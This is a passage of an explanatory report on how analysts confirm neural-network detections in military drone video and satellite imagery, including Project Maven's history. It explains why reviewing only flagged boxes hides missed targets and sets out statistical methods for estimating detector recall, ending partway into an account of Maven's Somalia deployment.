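# Human confirmation of deep-learning detections in military video and satellite imagery

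## What it means to confirm a machine detection

In military image analysis, confirmation is the step at which a person checks a neural network's detection and accepts or rejects it. For example, the network marks part of a drone video or satellite photograph as a vehicle, and an analyst decides whether a vehicle is really there. The US military has worked this way since 2017, when the Pentagon began Project Maven to apply machine learning to its imagery and video. The practice has since spread to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) from imagery and location data. An analyst who looks mainly at the marked areas may miss objects the network left unmarked, and very little is public about how often that happens.

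The pictures come in two main kinds. Full-motion video is continuous video from a drone or other aircraft, which analysts watch live or afterwards. Overhead imagery consists of still images of the ground from satellites or aircraft. Some are optical images, much like ordinary photographs, and others are radar images, which can be taken at night and through cloud but take training to read. An analyst can see a moving truck many times in video but just once in a satellite still, where it may be only a couple of dozen pixels long.

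Video and satellite imagery piled up faster than people could look at them. Pierson (2026), NGA's former director for analysis, writes in *Sensing the Threat* that drones were producing video faster than analysts could process it when Maven began. She adds that sensors now yield more imagery in a day than the whole Cold War enterprise processed in a year, though she gives no figures. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* includes a forecast that the volume of GEOINT data may triple over the next five to ten years as new government and commercial satellites come into service.

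Analysts had too much footage to watch, and watching it was tedious. Cameron Stanley, who once led Project Maven and now heads the Pentagon's AI office, publicly demonstrated its software in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes him on the people who used to watch screens for 16 hours a day: "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things." The argument for automated detection therefore began at least partly with targets that humans had missed.

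Pierson traces attempts to automate the search back to the Cold War, long before Maven, and says that the target-recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s failed too easily when weather, light or terrain changed. Maven used deep learning, in which engineers train a network on many labelled images instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like. By her account, Maven moved analysts from exhaustive scanning to supervising the software. But she also complains that analysts across US intelligence and defence still do much of their scanning by hand. She wants machine-first detection to be the default and any manual scanning to require justification. The amount of searching by eye that continues alongside the machine therefore varies from place to place.

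### From image to report

Suppose a satellite photographs a rail yard where two tanks stand among the freight wagons. Programmes differ in detail, but a detector and its human reviewer handle such a picture in roughly this order:

1. Software cuts the image into tiles, because the whole picture is far too large for the network to process at once. With video, the software feeds in single frames, and a tracking program joins up the results from one frame to the next.
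2. The network turns the pixel values of each tile into a list of candidates. Each candidate consists of a box, an object class ("tank") and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. This package is a detection.
3. Software compares each score with a threshold that somebody has set. If the threshold is 0.5, a tank that scored 0.62 goes forward and a tank that scored 0.41 does not.
4. The analyst's screen shows the image with the surviving boxes drawn over it. The second tank is still there in the pixels, but nothing draws the eye to it.
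5. The analyst accepts or rejects each box. Some tools also let the analyst correct the class or redraw the outline.
6. An accepted detection travels onward with its place and time, into a database, onto a commander's map or into a written report.

The analyst's decision can also help train the model. If the model marks something as a tank and the analyst rejects it, the rejected box is a useful negative example. One of NGA's stated aims is to give its models more feedback from analysts.

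An analyst can read a confidence score of 0.8 as "right eight times in ten" only if someone has checked the network's scores against known answers in similar terrain and weather. Pierson, who advocates the technology, concedes that US organisations have little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores or uncertainty in operations. There is therefore little written guidance on where to set the confidence threshold, although the choice is consequential.

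Not every detection goes through step 5 before it reaches users, either. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Stanley told a conference in September 2026 that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite imagery now see it within minutes, with target detections already on it. In that account, he does not say whether an analyst has accepted those detections first. NGA already circulates some products that no human has touched, as its then director acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*.

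### Four outcomes and two rates

Any given spot in an image either contains a target or doesn't, and the network either marks it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for an invented example in which the images contain 100 vehicles and the network makes 90 marks above the threshold.

| | Mark | No mark |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle present | True detection: 72 | Missed target: 28 |
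| No vehicle | False alarm: 18 | Correct silence: everywhere else |

Precision is the share of detections that are real targets:

precision = true detections / (true detections + false alarms) = 72 / 90 = 80%

Recall is the share of real targets that the network detected:

recall = true detections / (true detections + missed targets) = 72 / 100 = 72%

Precision and recall measure different kinds of error. When precision is low, analysts have to reject many boxes drawn around sheds and shadows. A detector with low recall misses real targets, so a commander's convoy could meet a tank that was visible in the satellite image but never flagged.

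If an analyst then rejects 15 of the 18 false alarms and, by mistake, two of the real vehicles, 73 detections remain, of which 70 are real. Precision rises from 80% to 96%. Recall falls from 72% to 70%, because 30 vehicles now go unreported, including the 28 that were never marked and the two she rejected. This kind of review is very good at removing false alarms, but it cannot recover a vehicle that never had a box unless the analyst also searches the rest of the image.

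Lowering the threshold can also find some of the unmarked vehicles, but it adds false detections. The same network might then produce 160 marks, 85 of them real, which raises recall to 85% and lowers precision to 53%. The analyst would have to judge 70 more boxes to find 13 more vehicles. For a fixed network and set of images, every threshold involves this trade-off between recall and precision. A precision figure is therefore of little use without the recall at the same threshold, and vice versa, because marking nearly everything raises recall and marking only the most obvious vehicles usually raises precision.

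These figures depend on a matching rule and an answer key. The matching rule is needed because a box rarely fits its object exactly. Testers commonly divide the area where the machine's box and the correct box overlap by the total area they cover, and count a hit when the result passes an agreed value, often one half. A stricter rule lowers both rates even if the network is unchanged. The answer key is an independent record of what was in the image. A tester can work out precision by checking only the 90 marks, but recall also requires knowing that there were 100 vehicles, which the tester cannot learn from the marks.

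### What "accuracy" may mean

Officials seldom give either rate. They cite "accuracy" instead, which in statistics means the share of all judgements, positive and negative, that were right. This is a poor measure for object detection, because the cases where the model correctly detects nothing far outnumber all the others.

Researchers who test detectors generally use precision, recall and summaries built from the two rather than accuracy, because accuracy depends on how finely the empty ground is divided. If the same invented images are divided into 10,000 squares, with each vehicle in its own square, the network correctly marks 72 squares that contain vehicles and correctly leaves 9,882 empty squares unmarked. Its accuracy is 99.5%, even though it has missed more than a quarter of the vehicles. A program that never marks anything would score 99.0%. If each square is then cut into quarters,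 making 40,000 squares, the network's accuracy rises to 99.9% although it has found no more vehicles.

NGA's web page is a fair sample of how official sources use the word "accuracy". The agency writes of telling an object from a non-object "with high accuracy", which could mean precision, accuracy in the statistical sense, or generally good performance. It also writes of improving the accuracy of its models until they match or exceed human performance in detection, classification and tracking. These are separate tasks: finding an object, naming it, and following it from frame to frame. A network might be excellent at naming the vehicles it finds but find only half of them. Elsewhere on the page, accuracy refers to geolocation, or how many metres the reported coordinates lie from the true ones. NGA does not define the word or attach a number to it in any of these places.

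When a speech or press release says a system is "95 per cent accurate", the figure may be precision, the share of the system's marks that are correct, or recall, the share of the vehicles on the ground that it marked. Measuring recall requires a separate record of the vehicles that were there. Often the reader has no way to tell which measure was used.

### Confirming, identifying and approving

An analyst who correctly confirms a box labelled "tank" has established only that a tank is there, not which type it is. Pierson notes that "tank" or "truck" is often enough for general analysis, but that targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, and that the difference can have legal and escalation consequences. These Soviet and Russian designs look much alike from above. Training a detector to distinguish them requires finely labelled images, which are hard to obtain and become outdated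 when an adversary modifies its equipment or uses decoys. Even knowing the type may not establish whose tank it is, since both armies in the war in Ukraine use T-72s.

Approving an object as a target is a separate decision from detecting, confirming or identifying it. It depends on whether the object is a lawful military objective, who else is nearby, whether striking it is worth a weapon, and whether the person deciding has the authority. A network can detect a truck, an analyst can confirm it and a specialist can identify the make, all without error, and the truck may still be a civilian one carrying flour. Precision and recall, as defined above, do not measure whether targets are approved correctly, and a careful legal review of each proposed strike will not find a launcher that no one marked.

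These three jobs are easy to confuse in practice, partly because a user can now do all of them in one piece of software. In the March demonstration, Stanley selected an object on a map with a few mouse clicks and said, "Magically, it becomes a detection." The detection then moved into a workflow, the software proposed courses of action, and the user picked one and acted on the target. Because Stanley's "detection" came after a human's clicks, it seems closer to what analysts would call a confirmed object, or even a nominated target, than to a raw mark from a network.

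Headline figures also make the jobs harder to tell apart. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports defence officials' claim that Maven helped them find and strike over 2,000 separate targets in the first four days of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. This figure counts targets struck, but does not show how many began as a network's detection, how many detections analysts rejected, or what went unmarked, so no rate can be calculated from it.

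Officials say that people check a model's output when the stakes are high. Breaking Defense reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, named targeting, warning and the safety of navigation as areas where a model may need a human to double-check it. He did not specify what that check would involve, and a promise that a human looks at every target does not establish how thoroughly that person examines the image.

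### Who runs which part of Maven

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven, officially the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, in a memo of 26 April 2017. Its first purpose, according to Defense One (2022), was to help analysts with the flood of drone footage from the Middle East. It was in operational use by early 2018. In April 2022 NGA announced that it would take over Maven during the following fiscal year. The agency dates the handover to January 2023 and says it received the GEOINT aspects of the project.

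Since then "Maven" has meant at least two things. NGA runs NGA Maven, the computer-vision part, which consists of the networks that mark objects in imagery and video, the labelled data behind them and the resulting detections. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs Maven Smart System, software built by Palantir that shows commanders and targeting staff detections on one map together with intelligence reports and other data.

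NGA Maven and Maven Smart System overlap. NGA feeds its detections into several other platforms, and MeriTalk (2025) reported that the agency had given Palantir a $28 million contract to widen its analysts' access to Maven Smart System. Even people close to the work use the names imprecisely. NGA's page dates NGA Maven from 2017, when the parent project began, and Pierson calls Maven Smart System the Army's.

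This explains why published accounts disagree about when Maven became a "program of record", the Pentagon's term for a programme with its own budget line and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. NGA Maven received the designation first. Defense Daily reported that NGA granted it effective 7 November 2023, after nine months of work on requirements and approvals. A year later, ExecutiveGov (2024) quoted the agency describing NGA Maven as a program of record already in use.

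Maven Smart System was still a prototype in May 2024, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million to take it into production, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion.

The later date applies to this second part. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven Smart System become a program of record by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), based on a copy of the memo, reports that he also ordered the system's administration, oversight and support to move from NGA to a program office in the CDAO. He told the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense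 for Research and Engineering to replace NGA as authorizing official, the role that approves a system to run on government networks. GovConWire more broadly describes a transfer of "the Maven program" out of NGA within 30 days, which could easily be read to include the computer vision. The passages DefenseScoop quotes concern only Maven Smart System. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book on Project Maven, told the outlet that she read the memo as changing nothing for NGA's Maven, but that she planned to check.

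The transfer seems to have happened, since Maven Smart System is certainly in the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) now. CDAO's *Colonel Melissa Solsbury*, a staff page from the summer of 2026, lists a program director for the system, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported the appointment in August. In November the office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* lists Maven Smart System among the programmes the office supports.

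This is weaker evidence than it looks because the same office was already buying and running the software before Feinberg wrote his memo. He told NGA to give up something narrower, and no official has publicly confirmed that the agency handed over all of it.

The September deadline is in a similar state. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) quotes budget papers in which officials justify a large increase by the move to program-of-record status, with more than $1.5 billion of the request meant to widen access to Maven Smart System. The papers show what officials intended and requested. In late November, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) still described the designation as something the leadership had directed, and did not report that it had taken effect. An anonymous source told Vincent that Solsbury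 had already left as program director, and Pentagon spokespeople would not say who, if anyone, had replaced her.

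## Why checking only flagged objects hides the missed ones

When an analyst looks only at the detector's boxes, the recall of her confirmed list depends on two shares. If the detector marks a share *d* of the real targets, and the analyst accepts a share *a* of the real targets among the boxes, then

final recall = *d* × *a*

Neither share can exceed 1, so final recall can't exceed *d*, the detector's own recall, even if the analyst makes no mistakes.

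Suppose a large set of satellite images contains 1,000 vehicles. The detector draws boxes around 700 of them and around 300 things that aren't vehicles. Analysts accept 665 (95%) of the correct boxes and 30 (10%) of the false ones. The confirmed list then has 695 entries, of which 95.7% are correct, but it lacks 335 vehicles. Analysts wrongly rejected 35 of these, which a colleague could still recover from the review log, but the log has no record of the other 300 because the detector never marked them.

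Now suppose that the same images held 2,000 vehicles and the detector still marked only 700.

| | 1,000 vehicles | 2,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Boxes accepted | 695 | 695 |
| Precision of the confirmed list | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Vehicles not on the list | 335 | 1,335 |
| Final recall | 66.5% | 33% |

Analysts review only the objects the detector flags, so the review log is the same whether or not the detector missed other vehicles. The log contains useful information, such as how often analysts reject a box and whether they disagree, but nobody can use it to work out how many vehicles there were. A commander can therefore rely on the list of confirmed detections when it shows a vehicle at a given spot, but much less when it shows none in a given valley.

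*The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) describes a similar case in a large collection of everyday photographs. A classifier proposed labels for each photograph ("guitar", "bicycle"), people accepted or rejected them, and annotators then boxed the objects that had an accepted label. For those labels, the boxes had a precision of 97.7% and a recall of 98.2%. But when two experts searched 100 random photographs for objects without a box, they found that the process had captured only 43% of the labels that belonged there, or 59% if they disregarded objects that were very small or badly obscured. The experts could see the existing boxes as they searched, so the audit wasn't blind, and the classifier had to cover 600 kinds of object. For these reasons, the 43% shouldn't be applied to a military detector. The gap between 98% and 43% still shows how much the result depends on whether the tester checks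 only the objects with accepted labels or everything in the picture.

Looking for missed objects also takes more work than checking boxes. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), a paper about errors in pedestrian datasets, notes that a checker only has to see whether an existing box contains a pedestrian to catch a false positive, but has to search the scene to catch a missing pedestrian.

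### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem extensively and call it verification bias. When a screening test flags some patients, doctors usually send them for a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, but send few of the others. This biases any estimate of the test's sensitivity, which is medicine's word for recall. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* states that if only patients with a positive result undergo the definitive examination, the estimated sensitivity is too high.

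Doctors can sometimes check only the positive results of a test. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of PET scans that look for the spread of oesophageal cancer. A doctor can biopsy a hotspot on the scan, but if the scan shows no hotspot, the doctor doesn't know where to take a biopsy. Image analysts can also search the unflagged parts of an image, if they have time.

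Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It uses the few unflagged patients who had the definitive examination to estimate what doctors would have found in the rest. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an invented example with 500 patients. A scan flags 100 patients, and doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with a clean scan, they biopsy 40 and find cancer in five.

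A researcher who counted only the biopsied patients would conclude that the scan had caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The correction scales each group up to its full size. The 50 cancers found in 75 biopsies become about 67 among all 100 flagged patients, and the five found in 40 biopsies become 50 among all 400 unflagged patients. By this estimate, the scan caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%.

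The trouble is that five patients carry most of the weight. Cronin and Vickers recalculated the result for smaller numbers of missed cancers among the same 40 biopsies:

| Missed cancers found | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

One patient more or less can change the corrected sensitivity by about ten points, and finding no misses makes it 100%. A 2004 study of a swab test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because its investigators had found no false negatives. A single false negative would have lowered the figure to 70%.

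Even in a large study, the corrected sensitivity can still be unstable if few misses turn up. In a heart-scan study of 14,273 patients, doctors had found 32 false negatives, and the corrected sensitivity of 65% was fairly stable. Cronin and Vickers estimate that it would have been 68% with 25 false negatives and 62% with 40. An agency that wants to know its detector's recall should therefore first ask how many missed targets its auditors have found.

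De Groot and colleagues explain that the correction also requires the choice of whom to examine to be effectively random among patients with the same test result. They add that nobody can test this assumption from the data at hand. It would often be false for imagery, because analysts who check unflagged ground probably do so near barracks and rail yards, where vehicles are common. Scaling up their finds to the whole desert would greatly overestimate the number of missed vehicles. Auditors can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which ground to check.

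### Searching a random sample of the unflagged ground

In a blind audit, people who have not seen the machine's detections search a sample of the imagery. In the earlier example, 300 of the 1,000 vehicles were unmarked. If the unflagged part of the imagery consists of 100,000 tiles, with at most one missed vehicle per tile, auditors who search 1,000 randomly chosen tiles should find about three missed vehicles.

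If the auditors find exactly three missed vehicles, their estimate of the total will be imprecise. The 95% interval for the expected count in such a sample runs from roughly 0.6 to 8.8. Each vehicle in the sample stands for 100 in the full set, so the detector may have missed anywhere from about 60 to 880. With 700 detected, its recall would be between 44% and 92%. The audit would take more than eight hours at half a minute a tile, and the agency still couldn't tell whether the detector was poor or very good.

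Finding no missed vehicles in a random sample of 1,000 tiles does not rule out a large number of misses. If there were 300 missed vehicles, such a sample would still contain none of them about one time in 20, so finding none is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with about 300 misses and a recall of 70%.

Auditors can narrow the range by searching more tiles. If they searched 10,000 tiles and found 30 missed objects, recall would lie between about 62% and 78%, and the search would take about 83 hours. Even that wouldn't be enough for a rare target, such as a particular kind of missile launcher, because the width of the range depends on how many misses the auditors find.

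Anirudh and Turaga (2014), in *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector*, tried to reduce the labour. They estimated a pedestrian detector's precision by having a person check a small, carefully chosen selection of its detections, typically 5 to 10% of them. For recall they needed the unflagged patches, and borrowed a trick from epidemiology, in which laboratories mix several blood samples and test the mixture. They blended pairs of image patches into one picture and asked a person whether it contained a pedestrian. If *n* of *T* blended pictures contain one, and each combines *s* patches, the estimated share of patches with a missed object is

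*p* = 1 − (1 − *n*/*T*)^(1/*s*)

With blended pairs, the auditors in the vehicle example would view 500 pictures instead of 1,000. But they would still expect to find three vehicles, so the interval would be about as wide as before. Blending also seems risky for satellite work, where a vehicle may be a faint smudge even in a clean image.

Auditors make mistakes too, and with rare targets their mistakes can swamp the result. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper about checking the answers of language models, gives a formula that carries over directly. Let θ be the true share of tiles with a missed vehicle, *s* the share of those vehicles that auditors spot, and α the share of empty tiles in which they wrongly report one. The share of tiles in which they report a vehicle is

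*r* = *s*θ + α(1 − θ)

In the example, θ is 0.3%. If auditors spot 80% of the vehicles and wrongly report one in 1% of empty tiles, *r* is 1.24%. This implies over 1,200 missed vehicles when there are actually 300, and the detector's recall would appear to be 36%. Auditors who know *s* and α can solve the equation for θ, but a small error in α would make the result unreliable. Having a second person recheck every reported vehicle is simpler, since a sample of 1,000 tiles would produce only about a dozen.

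Rechecking doesn't help with the vehicles that auditors fail to spot. Mixing in some tiles with confirmed vehicles and hiding their boxes does help. Auditors then can't assume that the machine found nothing in a tile, and the organisers learn how many known vehicles the auditors overlook. Tiles with detections also belong in the audit because vehicles tend to park together, so an unmarked tank may well be standing next to a marked one.

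### Sampling just below the threshold

Most unflagged tiles show only empty fields or sea, so auditors who choose tiles at random spend nearly all their time on tiles with no vehicles. They can use the detector's scores to choose more promising tiles. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and 5,000 of the 100,000 unflagged tiles contain a candidate that scored between 0.2 and 0.5. If 240 of the 300 missed vehicles are in those 5,000 tiles, auditors who search 500 of them should find about 24 vehicles, eight times as many as they would find in 1,000 unflagged tiles chosen at random.

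If they stopped there, they would estimate 240 misses and a recall of 74%, close to the true 70%. The estimate is close only because most of the missed vehicles in this example score just under the threshold. A launcher of a type absent from the training data, or a tank under a good camouflage net, might score almost zero. The other 95,000 tiles could contain 1,000 such objects and the estimate would still be 74%, because lowering the cutoff for checking from 0.5 to 0.2 still leaves everything below 0.2 unchecked.

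The remaining tiles therefore need their own sample. A sample of 500 would probably contain no vehicles, but there could still be up to about 570 misses among the remaining tiles.

Survey statisticians have a more flexible version of this method, importance sampling, in which high-scoring tiles are more likely to enter the sample and count for less when they do. Perez, Maji and Sheldon (2023), in *DISCount*, applied it to image collections. Their detector predicts a count for every tile, people count the objects in a sample of tiles, and the estimate is

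estimated total = detector's total × average of (true count / predicted count)

If the detector predicts 1,000 vehicles overall, and the sampled tiles have on average 1.2 real vehicles for each predicted one, the estimated total is 1,200. Perez and colleagues tested the method on birds in weather radar and on damaged buildings in 113 satellite images from the 2018 tsunami at Palu, Indonesia. They report that ordinary random screening needed 9 to 12 times as much labelling.

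The estimate is unbiased only if every tile that holds a target has some chance of entering the sample. A tile with a predicted count of zero has no chance, so Perez and colleagues suggest adding a small amount to every prediction. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) applies a similar rule to estimating how much content on an online platform violates its policies. Risk scores from the platform's enforcement models help to choose the sample but exclude nothing from it.

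For rare and well-hidden targets, this solves the problem in principle but often not in practice. A tile with one real vehicle and a predicted count of 0.01 has a ratio of 100. If a sample of 200 tiles included it, that tile alone would add 500 vehicles to the estimate above. Usually the sample wouldn't include it, and the estimate would be too low but look precise. Perez and colleagues noticed in early experiments that their error margins could be too narrow when the sample was small.

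The true counts in their bird test came from detections that people had screened and corrected in an earlier project, so those counts may leave out roosts that the detector never marked. The building test doesn't share this problem, because it used an existing dataset with labels for 31,394 buildings.

In *Active Measurement*, Hamilton, Lai and colleagues (2025) also retrained the model on each new batch of human labels. After people labelled 50 tiles from a photograph of a huge flock of swallows, the method estimated 11,977 birds, plus or minus 1,076, against a true count of 12,486. This is impressive, but the flock had thousands of birds in one picture, whereas the missed vehicles are spread over 100,000 tiles, with only three per thousand tiles.

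### Comparing two independent searches

Wildlife biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. This capture-recapture method works for vehicles too. If one search finds *n*₁ vehicles, a second finds *n*₂, and *m* vehicles are in both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose the detector finds 700 vehicles and a team searching without its boxes finds 800, with 560 in common. The detector found 560 of the team's 800, or 70%. If it also found 70% of the vehicles the team missed, its 700 finds are 70% of the total, so there are 1,000 vehicles. Together the two searches found 940, so by this estimate both missed 60.

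But "equally good" is a strong assumption. Vehicles under trees are hard for both networks and people to find. Suppose there are still 1,000 vehicles, but the two searches miss many of the same ones, so 650 vehicles appear on both lists. The estimate falls to 862. The two lists now contain 850 different vehicles, so the formula implies that only 12 were missed, when 150 were. The detector's recall appears to be 81% instead of 70%.

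Epidemiologists run into this problem when they combine disease registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that if a case in one source is more likely to appear in the other, the estimated total will be too low. The review recommends using at least three sources, because it is impossible to tell from two alone how far they depend on each other, but only one of the studies it covered had done so. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* deals with mild whooping cough in older patients, which, like the camouflaged tank, is harder to detect and so less likely to reach any register. It uses a formula that gives a lower bound on the total.

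Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, study a problem very close to confirming detections. Patients take two tests, and doctors examine only those who are positive on at least one, so the number of sick patients whom both tests missed remains unknown. Böhning and Patilea found that real data often contradict the assumption that the two tests are independent, and proposed formulas that allow for some association. These formulas assume that the association is the same in sick and healthy people.

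The second search should be as different from the first as possible. A second network trained on the same labelled images would be a poor choice because it probably has the same weaknesses. For an optical image, a better check might be a radar image that shows the same ground at nearly the same time. People searching by eye are also a reasonable choice, as long as they don't see the detector's boxes. Seeing the boxes would increase the overlap between the two searches and make the detector seem better than it is.

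Manually searching 100,000 tiles at half a minute each would take over 800 hours, which is the labour the detector was supposed to save. An agency could limit the second search to a random selection of areas, but the small numbers would again produce wide uncertainty intervals.

### Planting targets and waiting for later evidence

Testers can also create targets whose number and position they know. They might park real vehicles at recorded coordinates before a satellite passes, or paste images of vehicles into real pictures. If they plant 100 and the detector marks 70, the 95% interval for its recall on such targets is about 60% to 79%. That is much narrower than the interval from searching 1,000 random tiles, and the testers don't need to search any imagery.

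Deza, Surana and Eckstein (2019), in *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, used pasted targets to study people working with a detector. They placed small figures at 20 points in each outdoor scene, and zero to three of the figures carried weapons. Because they knew where every armed figure was, they could count one whose box scored below their threshold of 0.8 as a search error by the machine, whereas an operational review log would not have recorded that figure.

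Results from planted targets apply only to the kinds of target that the testers thought of and could obtain. An army can park its own trucks in a desert, but it will have trouble reproducing an adversary's newest launcher, carefully hidden by its crew. Vehicles pasted into images may also have slightly wrong edges or shadows, which could make them easier or harder for a network to detect than real ones. Sending planted targets through the normal workflow tests the analysts as well, but the organisers must then make sure that none of these targets appear on a commander's map as real.

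Later evidence avoids this artificiality. A drone may fly over the same place a day later, a radio intercept may reveal a unit, or troops may find tracks and wreckage. Someone can then check whether the target was visible in the original image and what score the detector gave it. This is possible only if the agency has kept the image and the candidates that scored below the threshold.

Such evidence proves that some targets were missed and is very valuable for learning what kinds they are. It is a much weaker measure of how many were missed, because some targets are more likely to be noticed than others. A launcher will be noticed if it fires, but may never be if it stays inactive in a barn.

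De Groot and colleagues call this problem differential verification, meaning that positive and negative results are checked by different standards. In a study of a simple elbow test, patients who couldn't straighten their arm were due to have an X-ray, while those who could, and so passed the test, were due to have a telephone call after 7 to 10 days. A small fracture that had stopped hurting by then would therefore be counted as no fracture. However, 181 patients who passed also had an X-ray. When researchers used these X-rays to correct the figures, the share of patients who passed and had no fracture fell below the 97% that the test needed. The equivalent for detections would be to check every accepted box against a fresh image but treat every unmarked field as empty until someone reports otherwise.

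### What a lower threshold does to the workload

The most direct remedy is to lower the detection threshold so that analysts see more boxes. In the example, suppose this raises the marked vehicles from 700 to 850 and the false alarms from 300 to 3,150. Analysts would then judge 4,000 boxes instead of 1,000, and the extra 3,000 would contain 150 vehicles, or one in 20.

How long that takes depends on the imagery. Annotators for *The Open Images Dataset V4* needed 3.5 seconds on average to judge a box in an everyday photograph. Perez and colleagues cite a bird study in which people spent 184 hours vetting nearly 64,000 radar detections, or about ten seconds each. At ten seconds each, the analysts' work on the vehicles would increase from under three hours to about eleven.

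If analysts still accept 10% of false alarms, the confirmed list would also include 315 of them instead of 30, and its precision would fall from 95.7% to 72%. To prevent this, analysts would have to examine each box more carefully while reviewing four times as many.

The analysts' habits may also change. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) found that people who saw only an image classifier's high-confidence answers changed fewer of its labels and trusted it more. An analyst who sees many false detections, such as sheds and shadows, may instead start to dismiss boxes quickly. If she accepted only 78% of the correct boxes instead of 95%, final recall would be 0.85 × 0.78, or 66%, and the extra eight hours would have gained nothing.

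Lowering the score threshold does not reveal a target if the detector produced no candidate for it at any score. It also does not make the number of remaining misses any more certain.

### When the argument fails

Everything so far rests on the premise that the analyst looks only at the boxes. If she also searches the rest of the image and finds a share *u* of the unmarked targets, then

final recall = *d* × *a* + (1 − *d*) × *u*

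With *u* at 40%, she would find 120 of the 300 unmarked vehicles, and final recall would rise from 66.5% to 78.5%. Experiments are needed to measure how much people actually search outside the marks. An agency could also learn something from its own records if its software logs the targets that analysts add by hand. If they add 120 vehicles that a second check confirms, the detector missed at least 120. A log with no additions may mean that the detector missed nothing or that nobody searched outside the marks.

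Repeated images also weaken the argument, especially for full-motion video and satellites that return often. If the detector has a 70% chance of marking a vehicle in each image, independently of the other images, it will mark 97% of vehicles at least once in three images. Successive video frames are far from independent, because they show the same truck from almost the same angle in the same light. A second pass from another direction comes closer.

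Even well-separated passes may not help with the hardest targets. Suppose that 20% of the vehicles sit under nets and the detector never marks them, while it marks each of the others 87.5% of the time. Its recall on a single image is again 70%. After three passes it has marked nearly every exposed vehicle, so its overall recall is just under 80%, and further passes cannot raise it above 80%. A late detection may also have lost its value, since a launcher first marked on the third pass could have fired and moved after the first.

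## Field reports from drone video, 2017 to 2019

Project Maven's first detectors went to analysts in December 2017, about eight months after the project began. Defense One published figures from the trial in a report that Government Executive also ran, as *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). The software ran at an undisclosed location in the Middle East on video from a ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. After a few days, it correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. This rose to around 80% just over a week into the trial, after several updates.

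Maven's software ran on the computers that received the video. It drew boxes around objects, classified them and tracked them. A Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur then worked out each object's coordinates and put it on a map, which analysts had previously done by hand. Analysts were supposed to correct any object the software got wrong, so human confirmation was part of Maven from its first deployment.

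Defense One did not report what the percentages were out of. Most likely, 60%, and later 80%, of the software's marks had the right label, which would make the figures a kind of precision. But "of the time" could also refer to frames. At 30 frames a second, a parked car in view for 20 seconds appears in 600 frames. If the software labels it correctly in 360 of them, it is right 60% of the time. A man who dashes between two buildings in one second appears in only 30 frames, so missing him completely would lower the score from 60% to 57%.

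The article gives no count of the people or vehicles in the video that went unmarked. It also omits the hours of footage, the number of marks, the threshold and who judged the results.

The improvement is hard to interpret for the same reason. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, said the team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days. Removing false alarms would have raised the share of correct marks even if the software had found no more people. The updates may well have helped it find more people too, but the two percentages don't measure that.

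Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* later repeated the second figure as "an accuracy rate of about 80 percent". That sounds like the result of a formal test, which Defense One had not reported.

### The Somalia deployment

Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) gives a much less flattering account of the software's first months. She told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team took its algorithms to Baladogle in Somalia partly because a failure there would draw less attention and partly because a member knew a commander.

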